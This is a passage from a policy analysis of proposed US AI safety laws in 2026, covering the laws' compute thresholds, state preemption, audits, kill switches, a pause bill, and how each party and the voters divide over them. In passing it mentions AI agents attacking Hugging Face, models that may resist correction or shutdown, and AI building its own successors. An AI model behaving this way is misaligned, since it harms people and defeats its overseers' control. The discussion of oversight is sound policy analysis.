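| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Covered by the framework, risk summaries, incident reports, assessments and emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not covered | Not covered, because no third party can use it |
| Sanders–Casar | Covered by the pause | Covered by the pause |

The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million. For illustration, if a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, training the first model takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs about $52 million, well below the threshold. However, the bill counts the computing power used to develop a system, so the cost of earlier experiments might bring the model within its scope. At these prices, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations. As computing gets cheaper, the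 threshold will correspond to more operations unless the department corrects for this in one of its annual updates.

The smaller model could also come under the FRONTIER Act later. The bill adds the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. If the company used more than another 7 × 10^25 operations to improve the model, the total would pass 10^26.

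Only the Sanders–Casar bill, which uses the same threshold as the European Union, clearly covers the smaller model. That matters if developers can get dangerous abilities from less computation, for example by training a model on a better one's answers. But a low threshold also covers more harmless models, and the bill would halt their development completely, whereas the EU mainly requires paperwork and testing.

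If recursive self-improvement is the main danger, the internal model is the more worrying of the two, because a company could use it to build several successors before the public saw any of them. A law that applies only from release would not cover that work. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, which is probably its most important advantage over the Kill Switch Act. Casar said that his bill would also immediately halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", which would forbid this company from using its model to build successors.

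### Executive orders and the accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures for developers and legal pressure on states. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release but includes measures on national security risks, The Standard reports. Outside audits under the September accord are also voluntary.

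Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, the administration also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration needs a court or Congress for that, so in its legislative framework of March 2026 it asked Congress for a national standard that would override state rules.

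The government has some power to act even where measures are voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, after officials decided that their safeguards couldn't prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu describes the episode in an article promoting his bill, and says Washington had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" because no law set out when or how to act in an AI emergency. His account weakens the claim that the choice is between regulation and leaving companies alone, because the government has already taken models offline under a law written for another purpose.

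### How preemption would work

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the areas of outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. These areas include most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, any duty to accept independent evaluation under SB 813, and any similar duties in Illinois' SB 315.

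States would keep considerable power over other matters. They could apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, and set conditions for the AI their agencies buy. A state law that puts duties on auditors instead of developers might also survive. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules, but they would have to step aside if the US Attorney General sued first.

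Companies and states would probably argue in court about the word "new". It might mean only duties that a state creates after the federal law, in which case SB 53 would stay in force. But the section also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which suggests that existing ones would be blocked too.

If the bill did override state rules, there would be a gap before federal ones replaced them. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, because the bill sets no later date. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so California could lose its rules on frameworks up to a year before federal ones applied. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for reporting incidents. The first independent assessments could take longer than either, because that duty starts at least a year after the department licenses an organisation able to take on a client.

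The bill would also preempt state rules for some models that the federal rules don't cover. It requires incident reports only for models above 10^26 operations, but it preempts state reporting rules for incidents involving "an AI model", with no threshold. On that reading, no state could make the developer of the 3 × 10^25 model report a loss of control, and no federal rule would require it. A court might read the section more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI, but the drafters could remove the doubt by repeating the threshold in that section.

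In November Trahan switched to floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in place. The change would affect reporting deadlines, for example. SB 53 requires reports within 15 days, and the FRONTIER Act within 72 hours. If the July text overrides existing laws, California would lose its deadline and couldn't adopt a 24-hour one. With a floor, the federal 72-hour deadline would still replace the 15-day one, but California could require reports within 24 hours.

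Companies object that a floor could leave them with 50 different sets of rules. This is a fair complaint about paperwork, since the same incident might require several forms with different deadlines, but it is less persuasive as an argument about safety, because a company can usually satisfy all the states by meeting the strictest rule. Deciding which law is stricter is a harder problem, because a state might demand faster reports but count fewer events as incidents, as SB 53 does when it requires an injury. A floor works well only if courts compare laws one duty at a time, so that a state can't justify a weak definition by pointing to a tough deadline.

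Full preemption makes more sense if the federal law is strong and keeps up with the technology. A state can change a law within a year or so, while Congress has not yet passed one on this subject. If the federal rules turned out too weak, full preemption would prevent states from passing stronger ones.

### Compute thresholds as a poor proxy

Nearly all these measures use training computation to decide which models to cover, and critics object that it is a poor guide to danger. Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation each year. A narrow system trained on biological data with 10^24 operations might be dangerous, while a story-writing model trained with 10^26 might be harmless.

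Supporters can reply that the threshold only selects models for a closer look. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, so it knows whether the law will apply, and it can't easily dispute the figure. OpenAI prefers rules based on a model's abilities, but discovering those abilities requires testing, and a law needs some way to decide which models to test.

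This reply works only if the government can change a threshold that no longer selects the right models. The Sanders–Casar bill would adjust it every year. S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but never lower it, even though it would require them to consider better methods, which are a reason to lower it. This is a serious design fault, because the law would cover fewer of the dangerous models as developers became more efficient. Letting officials lower the threshold as well would fix it.

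### Reporting and outside auditors

Disclosure and incident reports address the premise that people may fail to notice a problem in time. Their main weakness is that a company can report only what it knows, so one with poor monitoring would have less to report than a careful one. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest breach, and would have met this deadline by reporting it within three days of noticing.

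This is a reason to combine reporting with audits, which also address the premise about detection. The obvious objection is that nobody is qualified to audit a model while there is no accepted measure of whether it will resist control. The FRONTIER Act would require each verification organisation to propose its own tests when applying for a licence. Developers would then choose and pay the organisation that assesses them, so they might favour those with the easiest tests.

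The bill would require verification organisations to be independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding sources, and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. They could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. However, the bill would give them immunity from lawsuits by injured people, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, because one catastrophe would bankrupt them. But with near-total immunity, the main penalty for a careless assessment would be losing their licence.

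The standard may cause more trouble than the auditors. Safeguards would be "acceptable" if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to the test that compares *r* × *p* × *L* with *C*, and it has the same problem, which is that nobody knows *p*. Two organisations could therefore examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

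Auditors can still find many faults without estimating the chance of human extinction. For example, an outsider with a checklist and access to OpenAI's systems could have noticed that the company wasn't monitoring chains of thought during the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack. Audits are therefore more useful for checking whether known precautions are in place than for certifying that a model is safe.

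### Emergency powers

A shutdown requirement addresses the premises that a system may resist correction and that people may be unable to reverse the damage. The shutdown mechanism has to work from outside the model, because a model that resists correction may not follow an instruction to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to stop its system from running, and would let the government send inspectors to confirm that the company had obeyed an order.

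Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in support of the bill: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Beall expects companies that can stop their AI agents to win customers that others can't. This is plausible for a hospital or a bank, but if it were true of every company, a law would be less necessary.

An off switch helps only if people notice the problem in time, and the government could order this one used only after an incident. The switch also wouldn't work on a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, are already on thousands of other people's computers.

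The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". In an urgent case, the Secretary could do so before hearing from the company. The first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

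Some people will fear that a Secretary might use this power to punish a company the president dislikes. The bill requires written reasons and notice to Congress, and gives the company a quick hearing. But a court generally couldn't block the first order, so a company might lose six weeks to a bad decision, about as long as the delay Amodei called "very substantial".

The bill would also limit the government. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce probably could not repeat its June directive on that ground. A company that worries about arbitrary government power might well prefer this procedure to the current practice, where officials look for an existing law they can use.

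### The pause and the ban

The Sanders–Casar bill most directly addresses the argument that a company loses ground if it slows down alone, because it would stop every American developer above the threshold at once. It would also commit the US to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the American pause would take effect without them.

The pause would end when the new department had its full staff and its rules, not when researchers had solved a particular safety problem. Its length would depend on how quickly the president nominated people and Congress funded their positions. If opponents of the department kept it unstaffed, they would prolong the pause, which they dislike even more. Read literally, the restriction on modifying covered systems would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault,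 which is one of the few kinds of training that nearly everyone in this debate wants to continue.

One objection to the permanent ban is that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to make developing it a crime. No one can say in advance whether a training run will produce a system that outperforms people in most fields, and no one agrees on which fields count. The second half of the definition, on the ability to disempower humanity, is clearer about the harm but even harder to test, because nobody can safely let a system try.

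Supporters have a partial answer. According to The Standard, the prison sentences are for people who breach certain provisions recklessly, which normally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a researcher who was honestly surprised by a model's abilities would have a defence. Companies would also keep well within an unclear limit if breaking it meant 20 years in prison for their staff and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty" for the business. That caution is the purpose of the law for people who think superintelligence would probably be fatal, but it is a drawback for everyone else, because a company might abandon a useful medical model only because its lawyers couldn't tell how a prosecutor would classify it.

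A compute limit, which the bill already uses for the pause, would be easier to enforce than a definition of intelligence. But a permanent limit would have to keep falling as methods improved, and would eventually cover systems that nobody considers superintelligent. A ban would therefore be either vague or too broad, which its supporters can justify only if they think the risk is high.

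## How American politicians divide

Most Democrats in Congress want binding rules for AI, while most Republican leaders would rather leave safety to the companies and the president. But each party is also divided over how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, and the left sometimes agrees with the populist right. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

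### Trump's posts and his later steps

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay appeared, Trump wrote a series of posts on Truth Social. He said that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes another post, in which he mocked the idea of robots marching into American cities.

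Trump's reasons for opposing regulation were mostly about China and the economy. He wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). But on the same day, China's spy chief warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's control of the country. In a post linked in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Trump predicted that AI would be a greater engine of development than oil, gold or the internet. He added that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, and complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

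Someone could oppose regulation for these reasons even if the risk were real, so Trump's argument doesn't depend on the word "hoax". That word is also hard to reconcile with his claim that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He was probably thinking of the June directive that led to two Anthropic models going offline. The government issued it because of the models' dangers, so it treated at least some of those dangers as real.

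Trump may therefore object less to controlling AI companies than to laws that would restrict how he does it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Even people who trust his judgement might want a more permanent safeguard, because his term ends in January 2029.

Two weeks after the posts, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six chief executives, and in October he appointed a new AI "czar". The accord could lead to future regulation, AP reported, but he kept encouraging the industry to police itself. Trump has moved a little since September by endorsing outside safety auditors, which implies there is something to audit, but he hasn't accepted that a law should require them.

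He has also suggested that the federal government should own shares in the largest AI companies. NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea* found at least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed, including those of Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders made a more radical proposal in June, a one-time 50% tax on the largest companies, paid in shares. The public would receive dividends, voting rights and board seats. On public ownership, Trump is closer to Sanders than to many Republican senators. Sanders's plan has a drawback for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because it would give the government a financial interest in the companies' growth.

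### Sacks and Vance

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, answered the companies' September appeals more carefully than Trump did. The Los Angeles Times reported that he supported any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening, but told executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of wanting to form a cartel and of seeking an approval process that would protect them from product-liability lawsuits if their systems enabled a damaging cyberattack.

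Sacks is right that one company can slow down without asking anybody, but Amodei's antitrust concern was about several companies agreeing to slow down together. Sacks also relies on liability, which works poorly for harms that nobody can repair or that cost more than the company owns. His suspicion about motives was reasonable in September, but it fits Amodei's November proposals less well, since Amodei said that complying with a new law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

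Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026 he was among the leading Republicans who expressed caution, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Two months later he joined Trump in pressing Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang.

### Republican leaders in Congress

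House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump's posts by interpreting them much more narrowly than Trump had worded them. According to Truthout, Johnson told reporters that the president only meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% over the next century could agree with that and still want strict rules.

Johnson wants the companies to regulate themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", he said at a press conference covered by Roll Call, adding that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Of the main safety bills before Congress, only the Sanders–Casar bill would impose a moratorium, but Johnson also didn't schedule votes on the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, to which his objection doesn't apply. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats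 asked him to cancel the pre-election recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House left anyway, after passing a bill on the electricity costs of data centres.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, is more open to legislation. He told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without, in any way, harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been working for months on a bill that builds on one a Senate committee approved in 2024. The bill aims to guard against catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. But neither senator had published the text by mid-September, and Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, did not see any legislation as close to a vote.

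Each party blames the other for the delay. Thune told Fox News Digital that Democrats were trying to "politicize this" and were holding up his bill, according to *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), a report by the conservative site RedState. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, thought several bills already had enough support to pass and told The Korea Times that it was "very much a leadership issue". Both could be partly right. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block them, but in the House the Republican leaders decided what came to a vote.

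### Republicans who reject "hoax"

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the concerns weren't a hoax, and Tillis called them "a real thing". Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier". Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgement about voters more than about AI.

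They drew different conclusions from this. Tillis, who is retiring, wants the industry to work out its own rules in "a kind of Manhattan Project", after which Congress could turn some of them into law. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted a law immediately. He warned of a "Terminator risk", in which AI becomes something like an independent species that doesn't share human values and no longer works for people. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a kill switch.

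Kennedy used a procedure that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul told reporters that it would be "crazy" for the Senate to regulate a whole industry in a single day. His complaint about speed is fair, but one senator's objection is little evidence of how the rest would have voted. Kennedy gave a better indication when he told Fox News Digital that there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say".

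Some Republicans trust AI but distrust the companies selling it. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes members who dismissed the companies' apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. Many Democrats also distrust big companies, but these Republicans' distrust leads them to discount the risk instead of regulating it.

Others were worried well before September. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's official website. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, told the same meeting that one company's automated factory was the closest thing to Star Trek he had ever seen, and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

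### Hawley's populist case

Josh Hawley of Missouri makes the broadest case for regulation among Senate Republicans. He wants to protect workers, children online and communities facing data centres. He told The Korea Times that he also wants to make sure frontier models "are not going to blow up the internet and/or the world". In September he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

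Later that month Hawley used a hearing on rogue AI to demand that companies be liable for the harm their models cause. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which relays a Politico report, places this in a long series of fights with technology companies over social media censorship, traffic cameras and chatbots that endanger children. Most of his case therefore doesn't depend on AI being able to escape human control. His quarrel with these companies is also older than the September warnings, so it would continue if interest in those warnings faded.

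Hawley and Sacks both invoke liability, but Sacks uses existing product-liability law as a reason not to create a regulator, while Hawley wants liability for AI harms as well as federal testing. Hawley also told NOTUS that he was "not a huge fan of the government owning industry", although under his bill, officials would draw up options for handling superintelligence that include nationalisation. He could reconcile the two by treating nationalisation as a last resort in an emergency rather than an ordinary investment policy.

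### The 99–1 vote on state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. This is the Senate's most one-sided vote on AI regulation, with almost no division between the parties. It shows that very few senators were willing to vote publicly for blocking state rules without replacing them.

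The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium didn't necessarily want to regulate frontier AI, let alone fear losing control of it. Many of the state laws at risk dealt with children, deepfakes or musicians' voices. Senators could also have voted to protect states' rights, or because they wanted a federal standard first. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, told reporters 14 months later that the danger was no hoax.

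After the vote, Trump and Republican lawmakers soon tried again to pass preemption, Common Dreams reported. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill. When that failed, Trump signed his December order against state AI laws. Some Republicans remained uneasy about preemption. Mike Kennedy, a Utah congressman, told NOTUS that states make mistakes but "could also show the federal government good policy".

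### Utah's bill and the White House

His own state had just tested how much AI regulation the White House would allow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former sales manager at Google, had introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill's terms, which closely resembled those of California's SB 53, including the compute threshold, published safety plans and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

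The bill also required a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), Fiefia's inspiration was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Like Hawley, Fiefia combined catastrophic risk and harm to children in one argument. He rejected the "narrative" that a state must choose between innovation and safety.

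A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reason. Michael McKell, the Republican sponsoring the bill in the Senate, told KUER that the White House had national security concerns, but didn't explain them when asked. *Why the White House Wants Utah’s AI Transparency Bill Dead*, by Conservative Ladies of America, cites an Axios report that the White House told Fiefia he could do nothing to make the bill acceptable.

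The opposition surprised people partly because Trump's December order had exempted child safety laws from the administration's preemption plans, as Mondaq's *White House AI Policy Update* points out. The administration could reply that HB 286 was only partly a child safety law, since its rules on catastrophic risk covered the same developers as a future federal standard would. But the White House could then have asked Fiefia to drop only those rules, instead of calling the bill unfixable.

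Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, objected. He accepted that developing a model to compete with China was a national matter, but said that once companies "start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", he would get involved. The legislature still yielded to the administration. The Utah House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the state Senate, but Utah Public Radio's account is more specific. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill.

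The bill also had critics on the right outside the White House. Conservative Ladies of America, an activist group, feared that companies would have to verify users' ages and log their activity, which the group saw as a step towards digital identity systems. But it also objected to federal interference. The timing suggests that the letter hurt the bill more than these concerns did, though it doesn't prove this.

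In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. So a Republican in a conservative state can defy Trump's White House on AI and still win a primary. The result doesn't show how voters felt about HB 286, because they could have preferred him for many other reasons. A week before the primary, he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a draft House bill.

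Cox changed his approach after Trump's posts. In February he wanted regulation left to the states, but in September he asked Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, according to *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026). Both measures had been part of the bill that the White House called unfixable.

### Democrats between a ban and an audit

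Casar and Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, lead the party's most restrictive wing on AI. In early December Sanders said that Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency. He told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many leading experts say nobody can control, AP reported. In his wealth-fund proposal he made a separate argument about fairness, writing that the trillions AI creates should improve everyone's lives.

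Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Ted Lieu of California have looked for Republican partners instead. Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte of California, and Lieu wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Trahan told the September assembly that her bill should "just be the start". She wanted the Commerce Department to handle AI safety in public view, rather than leave it "buried inside the national security apparatus". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of his party's efforts. But some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws.

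Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sets stricter conditions for such a trade. She opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and wants independent testing and "real safeguards". She wasn't part of the negotiations over Thune's bill, which may help explain why he complained about Democrats holding it up.

Elizabeth Warren's argument is about corporate power. After the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December, she said his conduct showed why Congress couldn't trust technology billionaires to police themselves. The Nvidia scandal is good evidence against relying on voluntary promises, but it concerned chip sales and possible espionage, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic or OpenAI can keep control of a model. But Warren doesn't need to show that AI could escape human control, because her case for binding rules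 would apply to any industry this powerful.

Many Democrats put more immediate problems first. At the April roundtable, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effects on the climate. James Walkinshaw of Virginia worried that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data, and Dave Min of California feared "a revolution" if Congress ignored what was about to happen in people's districts. Maxwell Frost of Florida imagined Congress failing to act until "the house is on fire", though he also hoped AI would cure diseases and help the economy.

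These concerns compete for Congress's time more than they conflict. The same senator can vote to protect children from chatbots and to audit frontier models. But bills about children and electricity have much more immediate support, so Congress could pass them, claim to have regulated AI, and do nothing about loss of control. The September vote on data-centre costs was an early example of this pattern. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was coming soon.

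Senior Democrats outside Congress want the party to be more ambitious. Barack Obama said at a fundraiser with Jeffries that Democrats should "put together a framework for a very public conversation" about AI. Hillary Clinton proposed a commission that would move as fast as Trump's Covid-19 vaccine programme. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's former chief of staff and a possible presidential candidate, was baffled that Washington hesitated when the industry was asking for oversight.

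### Newsom from SB 1047 to SB 813

California's Democrats had this argument two years earlier. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued a company whose failure to comply led to catastrophic harm.

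OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Prominent Democrats also opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, objected that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms AI was already causing.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

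A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold, so his objection to the threshold can't have been decisive. It mattered more that SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure and leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and yearly audit. After the veto, Newsom had asked experts for advice, and in their June 2025 report they favoured more transparency, which gave him a reason to accept a narrower bill.

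In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, on independent evaluation, and AB 1405, on auditors. The two bills brought back part of the country's most ambitious AI safety bill, which he had vetoed in 2024, and he has now signed much of its substance in separate bills. When he signed them, AI agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and even OpenAI supported the new bills. It is hard to tell whether Newsom changed his mind about the risk or found that acting on it had become politically easier.

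### What the next Congress could pass

The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, counting two independents. They take control on 3 January 2027. Any bill the old Congress hasn't passed expires then and must be reintroduced. The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need if they all agreed and every member voted.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
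| Democratic seats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Votes needed to pass most bills | 218 | 60 |
| Republicans needed to pass one | None | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | Up to 31 | 11 |

A modest bill seems able to win four Republican senators' votes, given what Hawley, Kennedy and Cramer have said. Overriding a veto looks much harder, because it could take up to 42 Republicans across the two chambers. The "more than a dozen" who spoke to MS NOW had said only that they took the risk seriously, not that they would vote against Trump on a particular law.

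Democrats first have to settle which of them will write the bills. Lieu privately asked his leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI, a temporary panel outside the usual committee system. Jeffries, who will almost certainly become speaker, hadn't ruled it out by October. But by November several future committee chairs were trying to stop it because it would take work away from their panels, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader instead, and Schumer hasn't taken a position. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that House Democrats will formally settle the matter in the rules they adopt in January.

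The dispute matters because committee chairs decide which bills reach a vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). Without a select committee, AI bills would go to several panels with different priorities. Cantwell will probably chair Senate Commerce. Lofgren is in line to chair House Science and lists AI among her legislative priorities, though she told FedScoop that politics might make an AI bill harder to pass than one on fusion or quantum technology (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). More than 50 advocacy groups have asked Schumer and Jeffries to choose only chairs who favour binding rules and oppose overriding stronger state laws (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

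Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Besides switching to floor preemption, she would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, Politico reported. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would please Democrats who disliked the old preemption clause, but without Obernolte the bill would lose the Republican co-author who made it look passable in the Senate.

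Lieu's kill switch bill is better placed to keep support from both parties. Moran co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and another Democrat, George Whitesides, and more than two dozen House members have joined. Hawley and Blumenthal could bring back their testing bill, which requires less of companies than either of these. The ban that Sanders and Casar want has the least chance of passing, because it would need the support of a president who has spent months opposing far milder measures.

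Trump could sign some AI bills. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. A deal on those subjects is plausible, but it would not address the risk of losing control of AI.

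Democrats can investigate without Trump's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that members have promised, including one by Jeffries into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues expect Democrats to also investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committees could subpoena documents about near misses that companies have kept private, which would help Congress judge how serious the risk is even if it passed no laws.

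They could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, just as House leaders from both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. If he vetoed it, he would lose the rest of the bill too, and more Republicans might vote to override him. The only veto Congress overrode in his first term was of a defence bill.

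## Voters, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Any Republican thinking of defying Trump on AI has to consider what voters want. Polls show that large majorities worry about AI and favour rules for it, but they often worry about jobs, criminals using AI or nearby data centres rather than AI escaping human control.

### What people fear

AP and the research centre NORC polled American adults in September 2026. 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. People could call every goal important, so the answers don't show which one they would put first.

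The concern about speed predates the autumn's warnings. In February, before the attack on Hugging Face, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63%.

Polls on whether AI threatens human survival get very different results depending on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is close to the 37% in Politico's poll who called the risk significant or almost certain. So roughly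 a third of Americans see a serious risk of extinction, and about another quarter see a moderate one.

Misuse worries more people than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who have to choose also lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

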